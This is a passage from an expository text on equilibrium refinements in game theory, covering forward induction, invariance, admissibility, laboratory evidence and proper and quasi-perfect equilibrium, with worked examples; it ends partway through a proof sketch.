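Invariance conflicts with this principle. Adding an option at player 1's second choice, a lottery N that plays T with probability 3/4 and M with probability 1/4, leaves the reduced normal form unchanged because N only averages two existing strategies. N gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2.25 against L and 1.5 against R, while B gives her 0 and 1, so sequential rationality rules out B at the second choice. If player 2 gets to move, he must therefore be certain that player 1 played M, either directly or through the lottery. He plays L, so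 player 1 continues and plays M. A solution that is sequential in every equivalent tree therefore cannot include the equilibrium in which she plays T, even though (B, R) is a solution of the original subgame.

Kohlberg and Mertens had an independent reason for giving up the principle about subgames. When player 2 gets to move in G(0), he knows that player 1 gave up a sure 2. B would give her at most 1, so if she is rational she must have played M in the hope of getting 3. Player 2 should therefore play L, and player 1, who can foresee this, should continue. This reasoning is called *forward induction*. Unlike in backward induction, which considers only later play, a player assumes that an unexpected move was rational and infers what the mover was planning. Hillas and Kohlberg point out that the order of moves inside the subgame is irrelevant. If player 2 had to choose first, he would conclude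 that player 1 is going to play M rather than that she already has.

The inference depends on what player 1 gave up. If T gave her only 0.5, she could sensibly continue and play B, because (B, R) would give her 1. Player 2 then couldn't infer from her decision to continue whether she would play M or B, and (B, R) could remain a solution. The solution of the subgame therefore depends on a payoff that neither player can still get. John Harsanyi and Selten rejected forward induction in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection and required *subgame consistency*, which means that the solution of a subgame can't depend on the game around it. A supporter of forward induction can reply that the lost payoff matters only as evidence of player 1's intentions, and that player 2 would be foolish to ignore that evidence.

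Van Damme proposed a stronger version in 1989. In his example player 1 can stop for (2, 2) or continue to this subgame:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Either U or D might give player 1 a payoff of 3, so her giving up 2 to continue rules out neither. But (U, L) is the only equilibrium of the subgame that gives her more than 2 (the others give her 1.5), and van Damme thought only continuing to (U, L) was plausible. Hillas and Kohlberg see no good argument that stopping fails to be self-enforcing here. Player 2 would have to assume both that player 1 is rational and that she expects the two of them to coordinate on an equilibrium after a move that nobody expected.

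### What else a surprise might mean

Forward induction assumes that a surprising move was rational. Hillas and Kohlberg give a case where this is impossible. Player 1 can end the game with payoffs (3, 3), and she can get at most 2 if she lets it continue. If player 2 gets to move, player 1 has already acted irrationally, so he has little reason to assume that her next move will be rational.

Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, responded to this problem by weakening sequential rationality. His condition, like the forms of rationalizability that Battigalli and colleagues describe, applies only at information sets that a player's own strategy allows play to reach, so (T, R) survives the split even when x is between 1 and 2. Kohlberg and Mertens make the two trees agree by rejecting (T, R) in both, while Reny's condition makes them agree by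 allowing it in both. Invariance alone doesn't favour either approach.

Reny also considered restrictions on what players may believe after an unexpected move. The weakest follows from assuming that whoever deviated was maximizing expected utility. The strongest gives the backward-induction outcome in generic games of perfect information, where players see every earlier move.

Reny and, separately, Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine (1988) studied what happens when players may interpret surprises more freely. According to Hillas and Kohlberg's summary, if an unexpected move can indicate that the mover is irrational or, equivalently, that her payoffs are not the stated ones, then every *normal-form perfect* equilibrium is self-enforcing. An equilibrium is normal-form perfect if it passes Selten's test of trembles applied to the table. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine also showed that if the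 move can indicate that other players' payoffs differ from the stated ones too, every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing.

Doubt about player 1's preferences is enough to support (T, R) in G(0). Suppose a small fraction ε of the people in player 1's role enjoy B for its own sake and always play it, while the rest play T. Whenever player 2 gets to move, he infers by Bayes' rule that player 1 is certainly one of those who enjoy B, so he plays R. An ordinary player 1 who expects R gets 2 from T, 1 from B and 0 from M, so she plays T. This works for any positive ε, however small.

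The threat of a price war in the entry game also depends on doubts about the owner's payoffs, because fighting never benefits him under the stated payoffs. But suppose that a price war would be profitable in a few unusual towns, that entrants come only to those towns, and that the owner can recognise those towns only by seeing somebody enter. He would then fight whenever somebody entered.

Hillas and Kohlberg answer that the tree should already include all uncertainty about the game. If some players enjoy B, the tree should start with a chance move that represents this, which makes it a different game. They also think that players who are confident of each other's rationality would abandon this belief only on compelling evidence. In G(0), continuing is poor evidence of irrationality, because player 1 could be aiming for the payoff of 3.

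How good this answer is depends on two numbers that are not part of the game. Let ε be the fraction of people who play B for its own sake and δ the fraction who continue in order to play M. When player 2 moves, he assigns B the probability ε/(ε + δ), and R is optimal for him if this is at least 3/4, or equivalently if ε is at least 3δ. Forward induction in effect assumes that δ is larger than ε, though both are tiny. That seems reasonable when the stated payoffs come from a contract or the rules of an auction, and less so when they are a modeller's guess about what people want.

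### Finding the tree inside the table

Selten complained that the table loses information about subgames and information sets. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, showed that the table keeps much of this information. They looked for situations in which a player can decide as if she knew that her opponents had chosen from a particular subset of their strategies, because her decision makes no difference to her if they have not.

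The three-move game from the first section has such a situation. In its table, BU and BD both give player 1 a payoff of 0 against L, but against R, BU gives her 4 and BD gives her −1. She can therefore choose between them as if she knew player 2 had played R, as she would in the tree, and she prefers BU. Player 2 gets 5 against T with either strategy, so he can choose as if he knew she had played B. He therefore expects BU and plays R, and player 1 prefers BU to T, so the tree's backward induction can be carried out on the table.

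The general condition is *strategic independence*. A set X of a player's strategies and a set Y of the opponents' strategies satisfy it if, for any two strategies r and s in X, some strategy in X gives the player the same payoffs as r when the opponents choose from Y and the same payoffs as s when they don't. X and Y then form a *normal-form information set*. If the same block of the payoff table is a normal-form information set for every player, it works like a subgame.

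In Hillas and Kohlberg's game with the (5, 4) option, the rows for U and D form such a block, because player 2's choice doesn't matter if player 1 stops. Requiring an equilibrium inside the block rules out stopping without referring to the tree. The rows M and B also form such a block in G(x), so when x is between 1 and 2 the table alone rules out (T, R), as the split tree does. Swinkels and colleagues used this approach to construct counterparts of subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium and forward induction from the reduced normal form alone.

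Their work weakens the claim that the table loses information, but it doesn't show that the players' actual tree is irrelevant. *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023) explains that a normal-form information set corresponds to an information set in some tree with the same reduced normal form. That tree need not be the one people are playing. A single tree may not be able to include all the normal-form information sets, and in *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (1994) the same three economists worked out when it can.

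### Trees and tables in the laboratory

Kreps asked in 1990 whether anyone could find two trees with the same normal form that ordinary subjects play differently. *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* reports three experiments, on contributing to public goods, sharing a limited resource and coordinating, in which the order of play affected behaviour although the normal form stayed the same.

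Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson compared trees directly with tables in *A Laboratory Investigation of Multiperson Rationality and Presentation Effects* (1994). They gave subjects two-person games in both forms, all with the same equilibrium outcomes. Presentation significantly affected subjects' choices, and to the experimenters' surprise it mattered most in the simplest games. Subjects were much more likely to use empty threats, and to fear them, when they made a single choice from a table. This is roughly what one would expect on Selten's view, since people choosing from a table don't have to imagine carrying out the threat.

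In *Evidence on the equivalence of the strategic and extensive form representation*, Cooper and Van Huyck (2003) found instead that subjects were consistently more likely to make moves that gave the other player a meaningful choice when they played a game as a tree than when they played it as the equivalent table. The trees were small, with two strategies for each player, and players could see all earlier moves. Cooper and Van Huyck concluded that the difference couldn't be explained by subjects' ability to do backward induction, greater concern for the other player's payoff, or differences in how much a mistake cost.

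Such effects often do not appear. Many experimenters use the *strategy method*, in which subjects state in advance what they would do in each situation. The alternative is *direct response*, in which subjects react to what has happened. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons of the two. Sixteen found no difference, four found differences and nine gave mixed results.

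Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, ran a more targeted test with 192 subjects. In a centipede game, two players take turns to *take*, which ends the game and gives the taker the larger of two payoffs, or *pass*. In one version, taking at the first stage gives the taker 1 and the other player 0, and each pass adds 0.8 to both amounts. Someone who passes just before the opponent takes therefore gets 0.2 less than by taking. Every Nash equilibrium has player 1 taking immediately, whether the players use a tree or a table. The games had six stages, and each subject played six of them under three methods:

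| Method | What the subject did | Average final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct response | Moved when the game reached them | 3.859 |
| Full strategy | Chose take or pass for all three of their stages in advance | 3.861 |
| Reduced strategy | Chose one stage at which to take, or always to pass | 4.002 |

(Hu and colleagues counted a game in which nobody took as ending at stage 7.)

Playing the tree (direct response) and filling in a complete plan (the full method) gave almost identical averages. Games ended significantly later under the reduced method than under direct response (p = 0.044) or the full method (p = 0.025). The full method differs from the reduced method only in requiring subjects to plan for stages that their own earlier choices rule out, so merging duplicate strategies, which theorists treat as the most harmless step, had a detectable effect.

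Hu and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which each player thinks that the others reason less deeply, and the least sophisticated players choose at random. A random player takes at the first opportunity half of the time when choosing between "take" and "pass", but only a quarter of the time when choosing from a list of four plans. With the list, more sophisticated players therefore expect others to take later, so they pass for longer themselves.

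The effect was small, about a seventh of a stage, and it didn't vary as the model predicted. The average gap between the reduced method and direct response was 0.118 stages in the three games chosen to produce a large effect and 0.167 in the three chosen to produce a small one. The model fitted better when it also allowed for mistakes, with larger losses making a mistake less likely. Subjects always used direct response last, because they learned results during it, so experience may have affected its comparison with the reduced method. The order of the other two methods alternated between sessions.

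None of these experiments contradicts Hillas and Kohlberg, whose claim was not about how people play, but they matter to an economist who wants to use an invariant solution for prediction. In centipede games, though, the difference between methods is a minor problem for prediction, because in theory play should end at stage 1 and on average it ended near stage 4.

### What players can learn from each other

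Clark and colleagues give a reason why the tree could matter even to fully rational players. They study large populations whose members repeatedly meet strangers, don't know at first how others play, and learn from what they see. A player may try an unpromising move just to find out how opponents respond. Clark and colleagues call a pattern of play *patiently stable* if it can persist when players are patient and live long enough to learn a great deal.

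Clark and colleagues prove that splitting one player's move does not change which patterns are patiently stable in this model, because nobody sees anything new during or after the game. They illustrate this with a pair of trees much like the two versions of G(x), whose sequential equilibria differ. The learning model therefore supports Kohlberg and Mertens on this particular transformation.

Replacing a tree with its table, however, can change which patterns of play persist. Clark and colleagues consider a game in which three players move in turn, each choosing Drop or Pass, and a Drop ends the game. By backward induction, all three pass. But another pattern can persist, in which players in the first two roles drop although those in the third would pass. People in the second role move so rarely that experimenting isn't worthwhile, so they never discover that the third player would pass. If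 everyone instead chooses a strategy from the table and sees the others' strategies afterwards, people in the second role learn this without experimenting, and only the pattern in which everyone passes persists. The payoffs are the same in both cases, and only the feedback differs. If the table is supplemented with a description of what each player observes in the tree, the pattern with the drops can persist again.

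*On the Relation between Games in Extensive Form and Games in Strategic Form* reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of learning and evolution. Trees generally produce dynamics with special properties that small disturbances can destroy, while the dynamics of tables are almost always robust. The entry game suggests why. While entrants stay out, owners who plan to fight and owners who plan to acquiesce earn the same, so experience favors neither plan, and a slight disturbance can decide which one spreads.

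Learning also gives little support to forward induction. In another of Clark and colleagues' games, player 1 can stay out, for (0, 0), or enter in one of two ways, and player 2 responds without knowing which way she chose:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **In1** | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **In2** | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |

Staying out strictly dominates In1, so by forward induction player 2 should interpret entry as In2 and play L. But both ways of entering reveal player 2's response, and player 1 may lose less by learning it through In1. If a newcomer thinks that player 2 will play L with probability q, she expects 7q − 5 from In2 and gets −1 for certain from In1, so In1 is the better way to enter whenever q is below 4/7. Pessimistic newcomers then experiment with In1, player 2 correctly associates entry with In1, and R remains his best reply. The pattern in which player 1 stays out and player 2 would play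 R is patiently stable for suitable initial beliefs.

G(0) satisfies the conditions of Clark and colleagues' general theorem for such games: T is player 1's only best reply to R, R is player 2's best reply to B, and B gives player 1 a higher payoff than M if player 2 plays R. (T, R) can therefore persist in G(0). A newcomer who gives L a probability below 1/4 will play B to test player 2's response, even though player 2 should disregard B under forward induction.

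## How sequential equilibrium admits weakly dominated strategies

In G(x), M pays player 1 either 3 or x, depending on player 2's reply, and T pays her 2 whatever he does. When x = 2, M is never worse than T and is better if player 2 plays L, so M weakly dominates T:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **M** | 3, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(T, R) is still a sequential equilibrium, because player 2 can believe that player 1 is much more likely to have played B than M. Player 1 expects R, and against R she gets 2 from both T and M, so T is one of her best replies. M would give her more than T if player 2 played L, but the definition of sequential equilibrium doesn't require her to switch.

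### Why the trembles don't break the tie

The trembles that support (T, R) include a small probability ε that player 2 plays L. Player 1 then gets 2 + ε from M and only 2 from T, so M is strictly better at every step of the sequence. But Kreps and Wilson use the sequence only to calculate beliefs, in this case player 2's. They test each strategy at the limit, where ε is zero and M and T give player 1 the same payoff, so T is still a best reply.

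A sequential equilibrium can use weakly dominated strategies even when play reaches every information set. Suppose three people vote simultaneously between A and B, the majority wins, and each voter gets 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. If everyone votes for B, no single voter can change the result, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is also a sequential equilibrium, because play reaches every voter's information set and Bayes' rule determines every belief. Yet voting for A weakly dominates voting for B, because it gives a voter a better result when the other two split and the same result when they agree.

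Selten's perfect equilibrium requires moves to be optimal against the trembles themselves, so it rules out both of these equilibria. In the vote, small independent mistakes mean the other two voters might split, so each voter strictly prefers A.

### Mertens's voting game

Perfect equilibrium does not always exclude weakly dominated strategies, as Mertens (1995) showed in *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*. Harsanyi and Selten had written in 1988 that it does, and had credited the point to Kohlberg and Mertens, so all four were wrong. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, quote Mertens's comment that those involved "should have known better".

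Mertens's counterexample is a game in which two players vote on which of them will make a decision. They agree about which decision is right. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision is made automatically, and if each votes for themselves, a fair coin toss determines who decides. The player who decides doesn't learn whether they were chosen by the other's vote or by the coin toss.

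In the version that Hillas and Kohlberg give, the right decision pays (10, 10). A wrong decision pays 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other, who at least isn't to blame. Player 1's expected payoffs are:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 votes for himself and would decide rightly | Player 2 votes for himself and would decide wrongly | Player 2 votes for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vote for herself, decide rightly** | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
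| **Vote for herself, decide wrongly** | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Vote for player 2** | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The first plan weakly dominates the other two. Player 1 loses nothing by voting for player 2 if he would decide rightly, but if he would decide wrongly, she gets 1 instead of an even chance of 10 or 1. The game is symmetric, so in the only equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies, both players vote for themselves and would decide rightly.

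Sequential equilibrium also allows one or both players to vote for the other. A player who gets to decide receives 10 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one, so sequential rationality requires both players to plan the right decision, whatever they believe about the vote. Given those plans, every combination of votes leads to (10, 10), so every way of voting is a best reply.

### Why perfect equilibrium does worse

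Selten's test gives every move a small probability, including a player's own later mistakes. Let e1 and e2 be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 decide wrongly if they get to decide. Suppose player 2 votes for himself. If player 1 votes for herself, each of them decides half of the time, and her expected payoff is

½(10 − 10e1) + ½(10 − 9e2) = 10 − 5e1 − 4.5e2.

If she votes for player 2, he always decides and she expects 10 − 9e2. So she prefers to vote for him when e1 exceeds 0.9e2. For example, if both error rates are 1 in 100, she expects 9.905 from voting for herself and 9.91 from voting for him.

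If player 2 votes for player 1 instead, player 1 gets 10 − 10e1 by voting for herself and a sure 10 by voting for him, so voting for him is better for any positive e1. When e1 exceeds 0.9e2, she therefore prefers to vote for player 2 however he votes.

By the same reasoning, player 2 hands over the decision when e2 exceeds 0.9e1. If neither condition held, e1 would be at most 0.9e2 and e2 at most 0.9e1, so e1 would be at most 0.81e1, which is impossible because e1 is positive. Therefore, whatever the trembles, at least one player strictly prefers to vote for the other, and does so with certainty in a perfect equilibrium.

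Every perfect equilibrium of this game therefore contains a weakly dominated strategy. Perfect equilibrium excludes the equilibrium in which both players vote for themselves, while sequential equilibrium at least accepts it along with the others.

The two tests disagree because they treat a player's later moves differently. Weak dominance compares complete plans and assumes that a player will carry out the plan she chooses. Selten's test treats each information set as if a separate agent controlled it, so player 1 has to allow for mistakes in her own later decision. Blume and Meier reduce the problem to a smaller game in which player 1 either keeps a choice or passes it to player 2, and whoever has the choice can give both players 1 or both 0. Keeping the choice and choosing 1 weakly dominates passing it on, but passing it on is part of a perfect equilibrium if player 1 is more likely to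 make a mistake than player 2.

It may be reasonable for a player to worry about her own mistakes. Blume and Meier also consider a single player who can take 1 immediately or wait and then choose between 1 and 0. In the payoff table, waiting and then choosing 1 is as good as taking 1 immediately. But they find it odd to risk a later mistake when she could secure her best payoff at once. Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium allows her to wait because it assumes that she ignores her own later trembles. The same assumption lets it avoid the dominated votes in Mertens's game.

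Hillas and Kohlberg's view that the tree should include all uncertainty about the game would also apply to a player who really is prone to errors. If the tree showed her errors as chance moves, voting for the other player might no longer be dominated. But in Mertens's game as stated, a player can simply make the right decision, and the trembles are only a device for testing equilibria.

### The case for admissibility

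The requirement that players avoid weakly dominated strategies is older than the refinements of Nash equilibrium. Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, called a statistical procedure admissible if no other procedure does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa included a similar requirement among the axioms for choice under uncertainty in *Games and Decisions* (1957).

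Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell's 1953 work on convex sets implies that, in a finite problem, an option is not weakly dominated exactly when it is optimal for some belief that gives every state a positive probability. Admissibility therefore requires caution. In G(2), if player 1 gives L any positive probability q, M is worth 2 + q and T is worth 2, so T is optimal only if player 1 is certain that player 2 will play R.

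Hillas and Kohlberg note that in two-player games, the equilibria that pass Selten's test of trembles, applied to the payoff table, are exactly those in which no player uses a weakly dominated strategy. With more players the two requirements can differ, but Hillas and Kohlberg still regard the test as a reasonable expression of admissibility.

Kohlberg and Mertens also derived admissibility from two other requirements, invariance and the avoidance of strictly dominated strategies. In the entry game's table, for example, Acquiesce only weakly dominates Fight. But in the original tree, the owner chooses after the entrant has come in, and Fight is then strictly worse. If the solution must be the same for the table and the tree, it must exclude Fight in the table too.

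A player can decide between two strategies as if she knew the choice would matter. In G(2), player 1's payoffs from T and M differ only if player 2 plays L. She would lose nothing by waiting to choose until she learned that he had played L, and she would then choose M, which gives her 3 rather than 2. This reasoning uses the approach Swinkels and colleagues developed for finding information sets in a table.

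G(2) requires a slightly stronger principle than the entry game, because only player 1's payoffs tie after R. Player 2 gets 2 if player 1 plays T and 0 if she plays M. Postponing player 1's choice until after L leaves her decision problem unchanged, but it doesn't determine what player 2 should receive after R. The argument therefore relies on the invariance of individual decisions, which Kohlberg and Mertens also used to defend the payoff table. This principle is more secure here than it was for beliefs about surprises, because M is at least as good as T for player 1 whatever she thinks player 2 will do.

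Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, call admissibility fundamental. They prefer Mertens's version of stability to a rival, essentiality, which tests equilibria against every small change in the payoffs. One of their reasons is that essentiality violates admissibility.

### The case against it

A player loses nothing by using a weakly dominated strategy if he is right about what the others will do. In a Nash equilibrium the players' expectations are correct, so player 1 can play T in G(2) without loss when player 2 will in fact play R. Hillas and Kohlberg explain that admissibility adds the assumption that strategies the players expect nobody to use still count in breaking ties. This assumption conflicts with deleting dominated strategies repeatedly and treating each deleted strategy as irrelevant. Somebody who takes the equilibrium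 expectations literally has no reason to accept it.

The requirement is also very sensitive to payoffs. If x is 1.99 instead of 2, M no longer weakly dominates T, because T's payoff is 0.01 higher when player 2 plays R. (T, R) is then admissible and perfect as well as sequential. If x is 2.01, M strictly dominates T and (T, R) isn't a Nash equilibrium. An economist with only a rough estimate of x can't tell which case applies.

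This objection is weaker than it looks, because the case for T is poor even when x is slightly below 2. At x = 1.99, T is optimal only if 3q + 1.99(1 − q) is at most 2, where q is the probability of L. That means q can be at most about 0.0099, so player 1 must be more than 99% sure of R to play T. Admissibility rules out T only at the tie, x = 2, where T is optimal only if player 1 is completely certain of R. An analyst who trusts the payoffs but doubts that people can predict one another so accurately should distrust (T, R) in both games.

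Doubts about the payoffs are more damaging. In the example of the unusual towns, the owner in the entry game had a good reason to fight because of such doubts, although Fight is weakly dominated under the stated payoffs. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, reviews several constructions of this kind and concludes that refinements may be inappropriate when the model leaves out relevant features. The results depend heavily on which features it omits. He also doubts that all such uncertainty counts as slight, since a possibility that seems remote at the start can carry most of the weight in a player's beliefs after an unexpected move.

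Admissibility can even exclude a standard prediction of economics. In Joseph Bertrand's model of price competition, two firms with the same constant cost per unit sell identical goods, and customers buy from the cheaper firm. If the firms can choose any price, both charge their cost in the only equilibrium, because either firm would otherwise undercut the other. But charging cost is weakly dominated by charging slightly more, because charging cost always earns zero profit, while charging slightly more never loses money and earns a profit if the rival's price is higher still.

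The conflict disappears if prices must be whole cents. Both firms can then charge one cent above cost, and neither gains by cutting its price to cost or by raising it. Admissibility gives nearly the same prediction as Bertrand in this finite game. The example is a reason to be careful about applying admissibility to games with infinitely many strategies, which the theories of Kreps and Wilson and of Kohlberg and Mertens don't cover.

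### Replacing a subgame by its value

Kohlberg and Mertens pointed out that admissibility conflicts with the basic step of backward induction, which is to replace a subgame with the payoffs of one of its equilibria. Blume and Meier's small game shows why the two conflict.

```
Player 1 --- Keep ---> Player 1 --- right ---> (1, 1)
   |                           \--- wrong ---> (0, 0)
   |
   +-------- Pass ---> Player 2 --- right ---> (1, 1)
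                               \--- wrong ---> (0, 0)
```

Each player's later choice is a subgame whose only equilibrium pays (1, 1). If we replace both subgames with that payoff, Keep and Pass both lead to (1, 1), so neither dominates the other. In the full game, however, keeping the choice and making it correctly weakly dominates passing it to player 2, who might choose wrongly.

The value of a subgame is the payoffs the players get if everyone plays it as expected. Admissibility breaks ties between strategies using the payoffs that result if someone plays differently, and those payoffs are lost when the value replaces the subgame. A solution concept therefore can't both accept every combination of a solution of the shortened game with solutions of the subgames and exclude all weakly dominated strategies.

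Player 1 has to look inside the subgames before deciding that Keep and Pass are equivalent. This departs less from backward induction than forward induction does in G(0), where an option outside the subgame changes which of the subgame's equilibria is acceptable. Here admissibility affects only the choice between the two subgames, and each keeps its only equilibrium.

### How much depends on exact ties

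Sequential and perfect equilibrium usually agree. Kreps and Wilson proved that, for a given tree and almost all payoffs at its end points, every sequential equilibrium outcome is also a perfect equilibrium outcome, and almost all sequential equilibrium strategies are perfect. Blume and Zame (1994) strengthened this in *The Algebraic Geometry of Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, showing that for almost all payoffs the two sets of strategies are identical.

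Their proof starts from a different description of sequential equilibrium. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of games in which players must make every move with at least some small probability. Blume and Zame explain that a sequential equilibrium is a limit of the same kind, except that the payoffs may also vary slightly.

G(2) shows what this extra freedom does. Suppose player 2 plays L with probability ε, and lower x from 2 to 2 − 2ε. M then pays player 1

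3ε + (2 − 2ε)(1 − ε) = 2 − ε + 2ε²,

which is less than 2 when ε is below 1/2. T is therefore optimal against the trembles in each of these slightly altered games. As ε shrinks, the games converge to G(2) and the strategies converge to (T, R), so (T, R) is sequential in G(2). It isn't perfect there, because perfect equilibrium doesn't allow x to move. Luo, Qian and Sun (2020), in *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium*, use the same device to explain a similar game in which the two concepts differ at a single value of one payoff.

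Blume and Zame then showed that such cases are rare. The probability of reaching an end point is a product of the probabilities of individual moves, so polynomial equations and inequalities can express the conditions for an equilibrium. Sets defined this way have a simple geometry, which implies that as the payoffs vary, the set of perfect equilibria can change abruptly only at payoffs in a set of lower dimension. Everywhere else, small trembles in the payoffs add no equilibria beyond those that trembles in the strategies already allow. In G(x) the abrupt change occurs at x = 2, since (T, R) is perfect exactly when x < 2.

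Pimienta and Shen (2010), in *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, extended the result to quasi-perfect equilibrium, as John Hillas and colleagues had done in a 2002 manuscript. Quasi-perfect equilibria never contain weakly dominated strategies, so for almost all end-point payoffs, sequential equilibria don't either.

Weak dominance itself isn't rare. In the entry game, Acquiesce weakly dominates Fight for a range of payoffs, but sequential rationality rules out Fight by requiring the owner to choose optimally after entry. The weakly dominated strategies that survive sequential rationality depend on ties between payoffs at different end points, such as the 2 that player 1 gets from T and the 2 she gets from M followed by R.

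Sequential equilibrium thus fails admissibility less generally than it fails invariance. Splitting player 1's choice changes the sequential equilibria throughout a region of payoffs, whereas even the smallest reduction in x makes T undominated in G(2).

But many ties come from the rules of a game. Mertens's voting game has nine end points but only three outcomes: a right decision, a wrong decision by player 1 and a wrong decision by player 2. Five of the end points represent a right decision. The generic theorems let all nine pairs of payoffs vary separately, as if the players might care which votes or coin toss led to the right decision. If the players care only about the outcome, only six payoffs can vary, one for each player at each outcome. When each of these changes by less than 0.5, voting for the other player is still weakly dominated and still part of a sequential equilibrium, and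 every perfect equilibrium still contains such a vote.

Theorems about generic payoffs can fail when the payoffs belong to outcomes in this way. As another example, Kreps and Wilson proved that trees with generic payoffs have finitely many Nash equilibrium outcomes, but *On the Generic Finiteness of Equilibrium Outcome Distributions in Game Forms* (Govindan and McLennan, 2001) gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for games with at least three players in which the payoffs depend only on a fixed list of outcomes.

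In the voting game, a slight preference about how the outcome comes about would settle whether voting for player 2 is dominated. If player 1 enjoyed making the right decision herself and got 10.01 from it, voting for herself and deciding rightly would strictly dominate voting for player 2. If she disliked the responsibility and got 9.99, voting for him would no longer be dominated. A modeller who sets both payoffs to 10 assumes that she has no such preference, and it is reasonable to ask how anyone would know that.

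The rules of an auction create ties between payoffs. Suppose two bidders submit sealed bids in whole dollars, and the higher bidder wins but pays the lower bid. The item is worth $10 to bidder 1 and $6 to bidder 2. Bidding one's own value weakly dominates any other bid, because the bid affects only whether one wins, not what one pays. Yet bids of $0 by bidder 1 and $12 by bidder 2 form a sequential equilibrium. Bidder 2 wins and pays nothing, and to outbid him, bidder 1 would have to pay $12 for an item worth $10 to him. Small changes in the two values leave this equilibrium intact, so predicting that people will bid their values requires admissibility as well as sequential rationality.

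## Proper and quasi-perfect equilibrium as repairs

Two other refinements fix some of the flaws in sequential equilibrium. Van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium (1984) is also defined on the game tree, but it excludes weakly dominated strategies. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) is defined on the payoff table, and the equilibria it selects are credible in every tree with that table.

### Ignoring one's own later mistakes

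Perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium both use completely mixed behavioural strategies b¹, b², … that converge to the equilibrium b. In a perfect equilibrium, each move in b must be optimal when everyone, including the player herself at her later moves, follows bᵏ. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, each move must be optimal when the others follow bᵏ but the player follows b from then on. Hillas and Kohlberg interpret the trembles in the first definition as actual mistakes, while those in the second can represent a player's slight doubt about what others will do, with no such doubt about her own plans.

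This change guarantees admissibility. Wherever a player first moves, her plan for the rest of the game must be a best reply to the others' bᵏ, so her whole plan s is a best reply too. If another plan r weakly dominated s, r would have a strictly higher expected payoff, because bᵏ gives every combination of the others' strategies positive probability, and s would not be a best reply. The argument fails for perfect equilibrium, where a player must allow for her own later mistakes.

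Blume and Meier quote Mertens's conclusion from his voting game that the "quasi" concept was "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself". They are less satisfied, because the concept lets a player put off a sure payoff of 1 and risk a later mistake. In their own proposal, *perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium*, players allow for their own mistakes but treat them as infinitely less likely than other people's. A player then takes the sure 1 immediately and keeps a decision she could make correctly herself. Every finite game with perfect recall has such an equilibrium. The drawback is that the players must disagree, since player 1 thinks her own mistakes are much rarer than player 2's and player 2 thinks the opposite.

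None of this restores invariance. In G(1.5), (T, R) is both a sequential and a quasi-perfect equilibrium when player 1 chooses among T, M and B at once, but it is neither when she chooses in two steps.

### Making costly mistakes rarer

Myerson's idea was that people are less likely to make a mistake the more it costs them. A completely mixed strategy profile is *ε-proper* if, whenever strategy s gives a player a lower payoff than strategy r against the others' strategies,

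probability of s ≤ ε × probability of r.

A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero. Myerson proved that every finite payoff table has one. Selten's test, applied to the table, requires only that each inferior strategy have a probability of at most ε, so it doesn't restrict the ratio between the probabilities of two inferior strategies.

That ratio rules out (T, R) in G(x). Suppose 1 < x < 2 and player 2 almost always plays R. Player 1 then gets 2 from T, about x from M and about 1 from B. B is a worse mistake than M, so its probability is at most ε times that of M. Given that player 1 didn't play T, B has probability at most ε/(1 + ε), which for small ε is far below the 3/4 needed to justify R. So (T, R) is not proper. It isn't proper at x = 2 either, because M is better than T whenever L has positive probability, so T would have to be rare. Properness, applied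 to the original table, thus removes both the equilibrium that violated invariance and the one that violated admissibility. (M, L) is proper in both cases, since each strategy is the only best reply to the other.

Proper equilibrium can also reproduce backward induction. The three-move game from the first section, in which player 1's strategies are T, BU and BD, has a Nash equilibrium (T, L) that backward induction rules out. Suppose player 2 plays R with a small probability δ. Player 1 then gets 4δ from BU and −δ from BD, so properness requires her to play BD with much smaller probability than BU. Player 2 gets one more from R than from L against BU, one less against BD, and the same against T. He therefore prefers R, so (T, L) is not proper.

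### One table, every tree

More generally, a proper equilibrium of a finite normal form corresponds to a quasi-perfect equilibrium, and therefore to a sequential equilibrium, in every tree with perfect recall that has that normal form. Van Damme proved the theorem in 1984, and Kohlberg and Mertens proved the version for sequential equilibrium in 1986. Two normal forms count as the same here if they differ only in duplicate strategies.

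The proof has four main steps:

1. Take ε-proper profiles σᵏ that converge to the equilibrium, and translate them into behavioural strategies bᵏ. At an information set h, the probability of a move a is the total probability of the plans that allow play to reach h and choose a there, divided by the total probability of all the plans that allow play to reach h.
2. Suppose that a is not the first move of any optimal continuation at h when the others follow bᵏ. Take any plan s that allows play to reach h and chooses a. Let r be the same plan with an optimal continuation from h onwards. The two plans differ only if play reaches h, which happens with positive probability, so r gives a strictly higher payoff.
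3. By the definition of ε-proper, s is at most ε times as likely as r. The plan r also allows play to reach h. If the player has m plans in total, adding up all the plans that choose a shows that bᵏ gives a a probability of at most mε.
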